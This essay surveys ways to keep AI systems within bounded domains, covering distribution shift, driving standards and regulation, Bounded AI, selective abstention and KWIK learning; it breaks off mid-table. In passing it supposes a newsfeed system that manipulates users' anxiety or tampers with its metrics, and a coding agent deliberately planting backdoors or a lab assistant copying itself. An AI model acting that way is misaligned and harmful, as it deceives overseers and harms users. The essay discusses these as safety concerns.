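# Restricting AI systems to bounded domains, and whether they can know where their learned rules apply

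## What it means for a learned rule to have a domain

Domain restriction means letting an AI system act only inside a stated set of situations, its domain. A robotaxi company may run its cars only on certain streets and in fair weather. A bank may want a chatbot that answers questions about banking and refuses all others. The reason is that machine-learning systems often fail when conditions change, and nobody can test them on everything, so people should use them only where tests have shown that they work. Engineers can often learn a good deal about how a system reaches its decisions, but it is much less clear whether they, or the system itself, can use this knowledge to tell where the decisions are right.

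### Learning a rule from examples

A decision rule maps inputs to outputs or actions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of safety methods, gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. The detector takes in a camera image and outputs the name of a sign. Nobody knows how to write down, pixel by pixel, what a stop sign looks like from every angle and in every light, so developers have a computer learn the rule from photographs that people have labeled with the right answers. The rule starts as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A training program puts a photograph through the formula, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this until few errors remain.

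Training produces a rule that fits the examples. The examples are also, in effect, the rule's specification, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For an input that lies between two training examples, engineers assume smoothness, meaning that its answer should lie between theirs.

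To estimate how often the rule is wrong, developers hold back some labelled photographs and count its errors on them. The training distribution, P, is the range and relative frequency of the cases from which the rule, h, was learned. The true error rate is the probability that h(x) differs from the right answer y when the pair (x, y) comes from P. If n test cases come independently from P, then by Hoeffding's inequality the measured error rate is within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the true one with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the rule works, and with 10,000 test photographs the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

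The guarantee also holds only for P. In a talk on machine learning and safety engineering, the machine-learning researcher Dietterich (2025) said that learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that the inputs met in use will also come from that distribution.

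A learned rule's error rate can change greatly when the mix of cases it meets changes. Suppose a car's sign detector misreads 1% of common signs and 40% of rare ones, and rare signs make up 2% of the test photographs. The overall error rate is then about 1.8%. In a region where rare signs make up 30% of what the car passes, the same detector has an error rate of 12.7%, although neither the rule nor any sign has changed. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem in medicine, when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. In a 2018 study cited in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Zech and colleagues similarly found that networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital.

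### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases met in training and those met in use. Probability theory splits it neatly in two. The joint distribution of inputs and right answers factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) is how often each input turns up and P(y | x) is the right answer to it, or the odds of each answer where the input leaves some doubt. If the distribution has changed, at least one of the two factors has changed.

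When only P(x) changes, the change is called covariate shift ("covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, where a cat still counts as a cat. For the sign detector, covariate shift might come from nightfall, fog, or a camera that has started to blur. A stop sign in fog still means stop, so a single rule could in principle be right in both clear weather and fog, and more photographs of foggy signs would probably help.

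A change in P(y | x) is called concept shift. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives a medical example. A model predicts from age, general health and a few other facts whether a flu patient will recover or develop complications, and doctors later start to count more things as complications. The right answers for some patients then change, even though the patients are the same as before. Similarly, a round road sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 kilometres per hour in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain. A rule that converted French signs into speeds would be wrong about every such sign in Britain, and almost nothing in the image would reveal the error.

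Concept shift is much the harder of the two to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no rule can stay accurate when the right answers change arbitrarily. The remedy is to learn from new labelled examples. The 2018 introduction likewise treats adaptation as impossible without labelled cases from the new setting, since estimating P(y | x) requires observing inputs together with their answers.

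The line between the two kinds of shift depends on what counts as the input. If the speed rule receives the car's position as well as the image, "50 in France" and "50 in Britain" become different inputs whose right answers never changed. The apparent concept shift came from a missing variable. Partly to allow for such hidden factors, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the right answer to an input as a probability distribution rather than a single fixed label. The paper is part of theoretical work on bounding the error in a new setting by the error in the old one plus some measure of the shift. Such a bound would be very useful for drawing the borders of a domain. But measuring a change in the right answers requires right answers from the new setting, and a system arriving there for the first time has none.

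### Knowing how and knowing where

Someone can know how a system decides, meaning which features it uses and how it weighs them, without knowing in which situations its decisions are correct. The National Academies mention an image classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs and relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence for bears. An engineer who discovered this would know something important about how the classifier works. The classifier gives correct answers on collections of pictures where the bears stand in snow and the dogs do not, but inspecting it cannot show whether a given collection is like that. To predict errors at a sled-dog race, the engineer must also know that sled dogs run on snow.

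Knowing how a learned rule works helps to establish where it applies, once someone adds facts about the place of use. People can also learn where a rule applies without knowing how it works. A hospital that checks a diagnostic model against a few thousand of its own patients learns that the model works there, but not why, and learns little about whether it would work at a nearby hospital.

The training data may not determine where a learned rule applies, as the sign detector shows. Suppose every stop sign in the European photographs is a red octagon with the word STOP on it. A rule that responds to red octagons and a rule that responds to the four letters would be indistinguishable on this data. A Chinese stop sign is a red octagon with a Chinese character, so only the octagon rule would recognize it. The octagon rule would fail on Japanese stop signs, which are triangles. Someone who knew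 which rule the detector had learned could use a book of the world's road signs to work out a fair amount about where it would succeed.

Plaut describes an experiment with the same structure in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a player jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained program collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the program jumped past it and continued to the right-hand wall. Getting the coin and going right had been the same behaviour in every training level, so the program could not have learned which one its makers wanted.

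### Three sets that need not coincide

Whether a Chinese sign lies outside the European detector's domain depends on which of three sets "domain" refers to. The first is the situations people meant the detector to cover, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). The second is the situations that resemble the training data, called in-distribution cases; everything else is out-of-distribution. The third is the situations where the model is in fact right, called its model scope. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw the three as overlapping regions in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They note that the ODD and the in-distribution region are in theory unrelated, but they draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data to match an ODD written beforehand.

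A rare European sign can belong only to the intended set. The developers meant the car to read it, but it appears in so few training photographs that the model never learned it. Hodge and colleagues use this as their example of a gap in coverage. They also describe a sign that the model fails to learn because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. If the training data had many photographs of that sign, it is both intended and familiar, but the model still gets it wrong.

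Suppose the makers intend the detector for daylight, but some of their training photographs were taken at night, and the model never learned to read those correctly. A new night-time photograph then resembles the training data but falls outside the intended domain, and the model misreads it. Real training sets can include such unintended images. Dario and colleagues worked on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. When they checked a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images against their written ODD, only 64% lay inside it, and they removed the rest before training.

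If the detector reads the Chinese sign correctly, the sign belongs only to the set of inputs the detector gets right, because nobody meant the detector to cover it and the training data contained nothing like it.

That happens often. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, removed all Chinese images from a worldwide training collection, trained 19 models on the rest, and tested them on Chinese signs. The models named between 91% and 95% of the signs correctly. The remaining training images came from many parts of the world, so these were not European detectors. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TSCLIP*, ran a narrower test, training on signs from just two countries at a time. After training on Russian and American signs, six standard image classifiers got 70% to 75% of Chinese signs right, while the team's own model, which started from a network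 already trained on a huge number of captioned images, got 94%. After training on Chinese and Slovenian signs, the standard classifiers got only 20% to 26% of American signs right, and the team's model got 54%. The test covered 46 common categories and left out many signs peculiar to one region, so these scores are probably higher than they would be on a full set of signs.

Whether the model is right about a foreign sign therefore depends heavily on the model and its training data. The makers' decision to leave China out of the intended domain doesn't affect this.

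The runway study shows how much two of the sets differ. Dario and colleagues tested their detector on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data, and it made an error on about 20% of them. They also checked which images lay inside the permitted cone of approach positions and angles, the part of the ODD that they could verify. The error rate, calculated from their figures, was about 19.6% inside the cone and 22.4% outside it. This is a very small difference for a boundary meant to separate where a system works from where it does not. The study tested one small model under a strict definition of error, and a better model might show a larger difference. Still, this model was right about most of the images outside the cone, and most of its errors were on images inside it.

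"Resembling the training data" is also imprecise. An online essay, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, argues that a split between in and out of distribution is too coarse, and compares the training data to an island. If a network learns forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is like a lake on the island, with training examples on nearly every side. A six-tined fork is in a bay, because it is familiar in all respects but one. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea. For a network trained on European road signs, a Chinese stop sign might be in the bay, and a Chinese sign with no European counterpart is much further out.

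### Four views and what divides them

Researchers and engineers have drawn different conclusions from this. Many safety standards for autonomous systems call for writing the domain down in advance and keeping the system inside it. Plaut wants the system itself to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond by asking for help or taking some safe action. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, distrust the written domain because a network works on arrays of numbers, and its actual limits may differ from any that people would describe. They would look for the limits in the model itself. *Broadening the training set for alignment* focuses on wider training, so that fewer situations are unfamiliar to the system.

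These views differ on four questions. Can a system use its training data to detect unfamiliar inputs? Does knowing how a model makes decisions show where its decisions are correct? Can developers confine a general language model to one language or topic? Can anyone specify a self-driving car's limits precisely enough to enforce them on the road?

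## The view that people should set the domain in advance

Driverless shuttles have carried passengers around airports for decades. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, treats them as an easy case because they follow fixed courses behind barriers that keep out traffic and weather. Their makers didn't have to build a vehicle that could drive anywhere. People who want to specify an AI system's domain in advance hope for the same advantage where no physical barrier encloses the domain.

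Supporters of this view argue that a bounded domain can be tested thoroughly. No company can test a car on every road in every kind of weather, but it can test one thoroughly in a single district in daylight. A limit also helps avoid weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers from the University of York, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight hits them at an angle. A maker who cannot fix the cameras can keep the car parked at those hours, even without understanding how its network processes images.

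A written domain also helps with distribution shift. Keeping a car in one country removes a good deal of concept shift with almost no downside, since a car that never leaves France will never encounter a speed limit sign where 50 means miles per hour. A written domain helps less with covariate shift, because it limits which conditions a car may encounter but not how often each one occurs.

### What an operational design domain contains

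SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. In one of its examples, a truck collects parts at a seaport and takes them along a prescribed route to a distribution center 30 miles away, only during the day.

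Makers usually set the limits at the point where the technology stops working, but SAE International notes that they may also consider revenue or business risk. This is another reason an ODD and the model scope can differ.

*J3016* also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, and a Level 5 system would have no ODD, because it could drive wherever a typically skilled person could. A full description of a feature gives both its level and its ODD. *Operational Design Domain*, an explainer from the German research institute Fraunhofer, describes a parking feature that works at Level 4 inside the mapped boundary of one campus. Its makers give no assurance about how it performs outside that boundary.

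Engineers can turn to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, for the conditions, which it sorts into three main groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs. It includes drawbridges because they keep their location even though they move. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

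The standard's rules for using these groups matter as much as the groups. A maker who lists a broad attribute accepts everything under it, so permitting "rain" permits cloudbursts. If a car can handle only light rain, its maker has to specify that limit, which in ISO's example is 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on each other, so a car may be allowed to drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. They can also include time, such as a maximum of two minutes in heavy rain.

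Shakeri (2024), in *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains*, describes an operational design domain (ODD) in set notation. If road type R can be motorway, regional or rural, and time of day T can be day or night, the product R × T contains six possible situations, such as (regional, day). An ODD is a subset of such a product, and the car has to check, moment by moment, whether its current situation belongs to that subset.

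Formal definitions are useful because engineers often misunderstand each other about these terms. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous wording in earlier definitions. Andreas Richter, a Volkswagen engineer, made a similar complaint about the industry in 2026, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Even ISO is inconsistent, describing the conditions at the place of use as often wider than the ODD and then, in the same clause, the ODD as generally wider. To reduce such confusion, the industry association ASAM (2025) has released OpenODD, a common format for exchanging ODD descriptions between computer systems.

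### A small specification

Real specifications can be short. Shakeri summarizes the one for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, as it stood in 2024. A driver could switch it on only in heavy traffic on a German motorway with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels, at speeds up to 60 km/h. The system prompted the driver to take over in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog or roadworks.

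Here is an invented specification for a driverless shuttle in a small town:

| Attribute | Permitted | How the shuttle checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | A mapped district of 6 km², except the street beside the school | Satellite positioning and map |
| Road type | Local and distributor roads without roadworks | Map, and cameras for new roadworks |
| Rainfall | None, or less than 2.5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
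| Light | From half an hour after sunrise to half an hour before sunset | Clock |
| Connectivity | A working data link to the control room | Signal test every second |
| Speed | Up to 40 km/h when dry, 25 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors and rain sensor |

The shuttle may drive itself only while all six conditions hold. If any condition fails, the shuttle has to fall back, perhaps by stopping at the kerb. Some brief lapses need not count as failures. SAE International describes a motorway system that requires visible lane lines but can bridge a short stretch of faded ones by following its map or the car in front. It prompts the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

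The table has a condition for rain but none for snow, so on a snowy afternoon all six conditions could hold and the shuttle would set off. Anyone thinking about winter will notice this gap, but others are harder to see. Hawkins warns that a condition missing from the ODD may also be missing from the safety work, and that none of the published lists of conditions can guarantee completeness. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything at the place of use, so it wants cars to have fallback manoeuvres. More detail closes some gaps, but it can make the specification unmanageably large. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and refining it wherever added detail turns out to affect the vehicle.

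### From specification to safety case

Engineers can calculate some limits from others. Shakeri starts with a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which permits speeds up to 130 km/h. At that speed the system must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. A car that relies on cameras alone cannot do this in the dark, so its ODD must exclude driving at 130 km/h at night. Engineers can work this out before the car is driven, which saves a lot of trial and error.

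Developers then use the specification to decide what data to collect. For the shuttle, they need pictures of local roads in light rain and in low early-morning sun, but not of motorways at night. The runway detector's developers used its ODD this way, discarding training images that fell outside it.

Testing becomes a finite job too. Suppose the shuttle's testers distinguish two road types, two kinds of weather (dry and light rain) and three kinds of daylight (low sun, high sun and overcast). That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and they can test traffic scenes in each. If they added motorways, heavy rain, snow, fog and night, they would have 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 combinations. ISO also calls for tests at and beyond the domain's boundary. Testers might check, for example, that the shuttle will not start in a downpour.

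The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Hawkins, the safety case for a car with an ODD has to include evidence that the car drives safely while the ODD's conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state by handing over to a driver or stopping. If the makers cannot show that the car is safe within those conditions, they have to tighten them further.

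A clock can enforce the shuttle's daylight rule, but only a working camera system can detect roadworks that appeared that morning. The written limit on roadworks therefore depends on the same kind of learned perception whose failures it was supposed to contain.

### Responsibility and gradual approval

Regulators can hold a company to a written domain. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, requires a manufacturer to state its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD) and certify that it designed them to be unable to drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also list conditions the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or black ice, and describe how they will react. Someone must sign each plan and report under penalty of perjury. If a car crashes in fog, investigators can check whether the company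 had claimed that it could drive in fog.

The rules also let the domain grow in steps. For most vehicles, the company must first drive 50,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD and submit a safety case. To add a new area or type of road, or to remove a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog, it needs new approval, an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. Heavy trucks need far more test miles. California's regulator can also shrink the domain by cutting a company's area, hours or permitted weather, and restore them once the company has dealt with the problem.

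Meeting the mileage requirements is weak evidence of safety on its own. If a car drives n miles without a crash, and every mile carries the same independent risk, then with 95% confidence the risk of a crash is below about 3/n per mile. For 50,000 miles, that limit is about one crash every 17,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case, and most of the evidence in it comes from the company seeking approval. Failures on the road have also shown that a signed certificate does not keep a car inside its limits.

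Other countries are moving the same way. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, makers would have to describe the ODD, present a safety case, and monitor their vehicles in use. A related UN regulation on approving such vehicles is still pending. In a July 30 notice, the United Nations (2026) gave its member countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

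One question in these negotiations is when a new town counts as a new domain. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let a company enter a new area without changing the operational design domain (ODD) if the conditions there fall within the existing limits and the company has considered them. It treats areas with different traffic laws or driving behaviour separately, which is sensible because moving to one can cause concept shift.

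In medicine, the domain can be a single hospital. Some researchers want each hospital to validate a diagnostic model on its own patients before relying on it, and to repeat the test at intervals because scanners, patients and diagnostic criteria change. A good result elsewhere is not enough, as shown by the pneumonia networks that did worse at other hospitals. With 2,000 labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within about 3 percentage points of the true one. But if only 1% of those patients have the disease, the sample contains about 20 people with it, too few to estimate precisely how often the model misses it. Each test also requires someone to establish the correct diagnoses, which a small hospital may struggle to do.

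### Bounded AI

An idea similar to the written domain appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers a world in which nobody manages to slow AI down or work out how to make arbitrarily powerful systems safe. The danger would then come from systems that people cannot interrupt and whose effects have no known upper limit. The post proposes instead building systems that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent serious damage there.

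An ODD limits the conditions in which a system acts. Bounded AI also limits where its effects may go. The post has a two-by-two table for this, which asks how large the effects can become and whether people can interrupt them, both inside the domain and outside it. For a surgical robot, one might fill it in like this:

| | Limits on effects | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | It may cut only the tissue named in the approved plan | The human surgeon can take over at any moment |
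| Outside the domain | It has no connection to the hospital's other systems | Staff can cut its power without harming the patient |

A system counts as Bounded AI if people can infer from its entries that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. Mateusz wants tighter limits outside the domain than inside it, since people usually have less control outside it. The less sure they are about the limits, the more they need to be able to interrupt the system. They also need to understand the domain well, so Mateusz rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, though some of its subtasks might qualify.

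If every ability an AI system might have is treated as a separate dimension, each system is a point in a very large space. Some combinations of abilities are enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence, and others are enough for catastrophe. The proposal depends on the post's conjecture that there is a usable region between these two thresholds, which it calls the Goldilocks zone. Systems in this zone would be very strong in a few abilities and weak in others. Mateusz leaves open whether the zone exists and how large it is.

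The post uses examples to specify which abilities a system should have and which it should lack. A laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it should be poor at persuasion and should not know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program checks each experiment before it runs. An AI surgeon first tries its plan on a digital model of the patient, and defers to the human surgeon when it is very uncertain and the stakes are high. An assistant for routine computer chores faces more checks as the chores become riskier.

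The scheme is harder to apply to the fourth example, an agent that writes software. The agent must be good at programming but unable to plant a backdoor on purpose. Planting a backdoor is programming, so it is hard to see how anyone could remove that ability and keep the other. Mateusz calls domains "high-risk" when the useful abilities are difficult to separate from the dangerous ones, and regards such domains as common. The examples listed include self-driving cars and medical research. In these domains, most of the safety would have to come from checks and interruption rather than from the system's ignorance.

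AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the post's best evidence that a bounded system can be valuable. But it answers one type of question and takes no actions, so it is little evidence about whether an agent could be excellent at chemistry and very bad at persuasion. As evidence that one could, Mateusz points to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, such as a model that could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. This argument is much weaker now, because general models have since improved at many things at once, and the post allowed that the unevenness might not last.

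Mateusz cites an older, similar idea from Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes AI services that each deliver a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler contrasts these services with a single agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Another proposal in the post is to train a scientific AI entirely in Sumerian, so that the language sets the boundary. All such schemes face commercial pressure, because a system that can act freely is often worth more than one that can't. Mateusz thinks Bounded AI eases this pressure by allowing agents to act within their domain, but doesn't claim that the pressure goes away.

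### When the solution leaves the domain

The main objection is that a task can lie inside a domain while the best way of doing it lies outside. Suppose a company asks a capable system to rank posts better in a social network's newsfeed, and measures success by how long people stay. The system might find better posts, but it might also find that making people anxious keeps them scrolling. It would then get its results by changing people, even though it only ranks posts, as the company specified. A system could also cheat by tampering with the measurements instead of improving what they measure.

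This is a much smaller problem for the shuttle, which can only steer, brake and accelerate. It becomes serious when a system reasons well about the world in general and its outputs reach people. Nobody can write a complete list of forbidden rankings, because the same post may be harmless in one sequence and manipulative in another.

Alignment researchers have therefore proposed limiting what the system knows. A system without a good model of human psychology will struggle to exploit it. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to extract out-of-domain information from the main network's internal representations, the arrays of numbers that encode its inputs. For instance, it might learn to predict from them how a conversation between two people will continue. Training also adjusts the main network to make this information harder to extract.

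Erasing everything about people would probably ruin the newsfeed, so the proposal allows as much knowledge as some simpler model that people already consider safe. One way to write the quantity that the main network minimizes is

L = L_task + λ · max(0, L_safe − L_adv).

L_task is the error on the task itself, L_adv is the adversary's error in predicting out-of-domain facts, and L_safe is the safe model's error on the same facts. The penalty is zero until the adversary does better than the safe model, which would mean that the main network contains too much information about those facts. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

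The obvious objection is that the adversary needs a precise definition of "outside", because it can check only for facts that someone has specified. Training would then favour whatever solution works best without alerting the adversary, which might depend on some other fact about people that nobody thought to include. The proposal makes learning about the outside world less rewarding but does not prevent it, and its defenders accepted that it would not work against extremely capable systems.

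One suggestion was to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Developers would start with a method that erases everything the system knows, then exempt whatever bears on the permitted subject. An unforeseen fact would then be erased by default, whereas a list of forbidden subjects would leave it in place. One possible test uses a translation system. If it learns to translate between languages A and B and between B and C, it may also become able to translate between A and C, and researchers could try to remove only that ability.

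A list of permitted knowledge still needs a boundary. In practice, developers would define the subject with a collection of example texts, which might imply a domain that is too narrow or too wide. Even a careful collection of papers on drug development would include studies of why patients stop taking their pills, which are about human psychology. The network may also not divide its knowledge the way people would, which is Ryan and McDermid's objection to written domains in general.

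## The view that the system should recognise unfamiliar inputs and stop

The town shuttle's specification did not mention snow, but a shuttle that compared each camera image with its training images might still have stayed parked on a snowy day. The best reason for letting a system find its own limits is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, but a system might detect that an input is unlike its training data, whatever the cause, and then stop or ask for help.

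Plaut reaches this view by considering the alternatives. Developers could try to train a system on every situation, but new ones keep arising. They could hope that the system will generalize correctly, but the training data sometimes leave the right answer open. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that was always clear. If a vase is then in the way, nothing the robot has learned determines whether breaking it is good, bad or unimportant. People could also watch the system constantly, but they may react too slowly, and there are not enough people to watch every system. If systems ask for help only when they need it, one person can oversee many of them.

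Allowing a system to stop may also make it only slightly less helpful. Plaut and colleagues told agents built on language models that they could quit a task, and should do so if they could not rule out bad consequences. The agents' safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness fell by 0.03. However, a car in the fast lane of a motorway needs a safer fallback than stopping.

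### Answering only when confident

A simple approach is to let a system decline to answer when it is unsure. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g determines whether the system answers. The system outputs f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a neural network with both parts built in, traces this definition to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

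Two numbers describe how well the pair works. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

E is the average over the distribution P, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a sign detector is shown 1,000 signs, answers 800 and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%.

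Lower risk usually means lower coverage, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the balance. A car maker might cap the error rate and maximise coverage within that limit. A hospital whose radiologists have time to reread 10% of its scans might instead fix coverage at 90% and minimise the error rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* how to cap the error rate of an already trained network. The network scores each possible answer, and they used the highest score as its confidence. These confidence scores only have to rank the inputs so that likely errors come near the bottom, so they need not be true probabilities.

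The method takes about 5,000 labelled images that the developers held back from training, sorts them by confidence, and searches for a good cut-off. At each cut-off it tries, it counts the errors among the m images above the line. If there are k errors, it calculates the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would be very unlikely:

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′, summing over j from 0 to k.

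Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m, and δ′ is a small probability. If b is below the target, the method lowers the cut-off to answer more images. Otherwise it raises the cut-off. With 5,000 images this takes 13 steps, so δ′ is a thirteenth of the total risk of failure that the user will accept, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set at one in a thousand.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network was right about 93.5% of the images when it had to answer all of them. With the option to abstain, it did much better:

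| Target error rate | Share of test images answered | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The 1% target was expensive. The figures imply that the network would have been right about roughly three quarters of the images it declined.

Geifman and El-Yaniv mention self-driving as a use for their method, with the car detecting situations it can't handle and alerting the driver in time. The method is good at finding hard cases in familiar settings, but its guarantee covers only inputs from P, the distribution that supplied the 5,000 images. If fog rolls in and the training images had none, the detector may misread a sign and still give its answer a high score. The driver would then get no warning in an unfamiliar setting, where it is needed most.

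### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. In its KWIK framework, an opponent may pick every input. With high probability, every answer the learner gives during the run must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance. The number of times it outputs "don't know" must also stay below a fixed bound, because otherwise it could avoid all errors by never answering. After each "don't know", the learner receives the right answer or a noisy observation of it.

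One of their examples is a bar with a group of regulars. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but does not know who these two people are.

Suppose the regulars are Ann, Bob and Cal. There are six hypotheses, one for each way of choosing an instigator and a peacemaker. The learner keeps all the hypotheses that fit what has happened so far. If they all make the same prediction for tonight, it outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs "don't know".

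| Who is there | Remaining hypotheses | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Two imply a fight, four imply none | Don't know | A fight, so Cal is the peacemaker |
| Ann, Bob and Cal | Both imply no fight | No fight | No fight |
| Ann | One implies a fight, one implies none | Don't know | No fight, so Bob is the instigator |

After two abstentions the learner can predict every later night. Each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses can abstain at most |H| − 1 times. The limit is five abstentions with three regulars and 89 with ten.

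The learner gave the right answer when all three regulars came in together, although it had never seen that group and did not yet know who the instigator was. Li and colleagues give a more striking example, in which a traveller chooses between three routes. Each stretch of road has three known features, such as [0, 1, 1], and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. From the middle route, the traveller knows that a [1, 1, 1] stretch costs 3 and a [1, 0, 0] stretch costs 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a [0, 1, 1] stretch must cost 2, although the traveller has never been on one.

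The data don't yet determine the cost of a [0, 0, 1] stretch, and a KWIK learner would recognize this. A learner that simply picked weights to fit the data might set all three to 1. It would then estimate the cost of the top route at 14 and keep taking the middle route forever, at a cost of 13, even though the top route actually costs 12.

KWIK learning therefore tests whether past data determine the answer, rather than whether an input resembles past data. I think this is the better test when a system can carry it out. The guarantee still holds under covariate shift, because the opponent could already choose the inputs, but it can fail under concept shift, because it assumes that the right answers never change.

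The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose Ann and Bob both start fights. The owner sees a fight when they come in together, and another when Ann comes in alone. The only hypothesis left is that Ann is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. When Bob comes in alone, the learner predicts a quiet night without indicating any uncertainty, but he starts a fight. For a network that reads camera images, nobody can write out the possible rules, let alone show that the right one is among them.

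Even when the assumptions hold, a learner may have to abstain far too often. The shuttle's specification was a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all be true. Suppose a system has to learn which of n yes-or-no conditions matter. If it is allowed to make mistakes, it can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner may have to abstain a number of times that grows like 2 to the power n/2, which is about a million for 40 conditions. Random outcomes can also require many abstentions. To estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, the KWIK algorithm abstains 738 times.

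Allowing a single mistake can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. With ten regulars and 90 hypotheses, the learner can side with the majority whenever fewer than ten hypotheses disagree, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then rules out at least ten hypotheses, so there can be at most eight before a mistake. If the learner sides with the majority and is wrong, at most nine hypotheses remain, and it needs at most eight more abstentions to choose between them. The maximum number of abstentions falls from 89 to 16. A bar owner would happily accept one mistake in exchange, but the method is no use where a mistake could kill someone.

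Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, considers KWIK learning as a way to predict how people would answer questions. The system would consult, say, 100 expert predictors and answer only when all those with a good record roughly agree. Otherwise it would ask a person and use the reply to update the experts' records. The article concedes that guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a linear formula.

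### Conservative concepts

An agent that acts in the world can create unfamiliar situations as well as encounter them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* suggests that such an agent should learn narrow concepts of what people want and stay inside them. Suppose someone has a set of numbers in mind, accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 as members, and rejects 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit these answers perfectly:

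| Rule | Whole numbers accepted | Accepts 7? | Accepts 9? | Accepts 21? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
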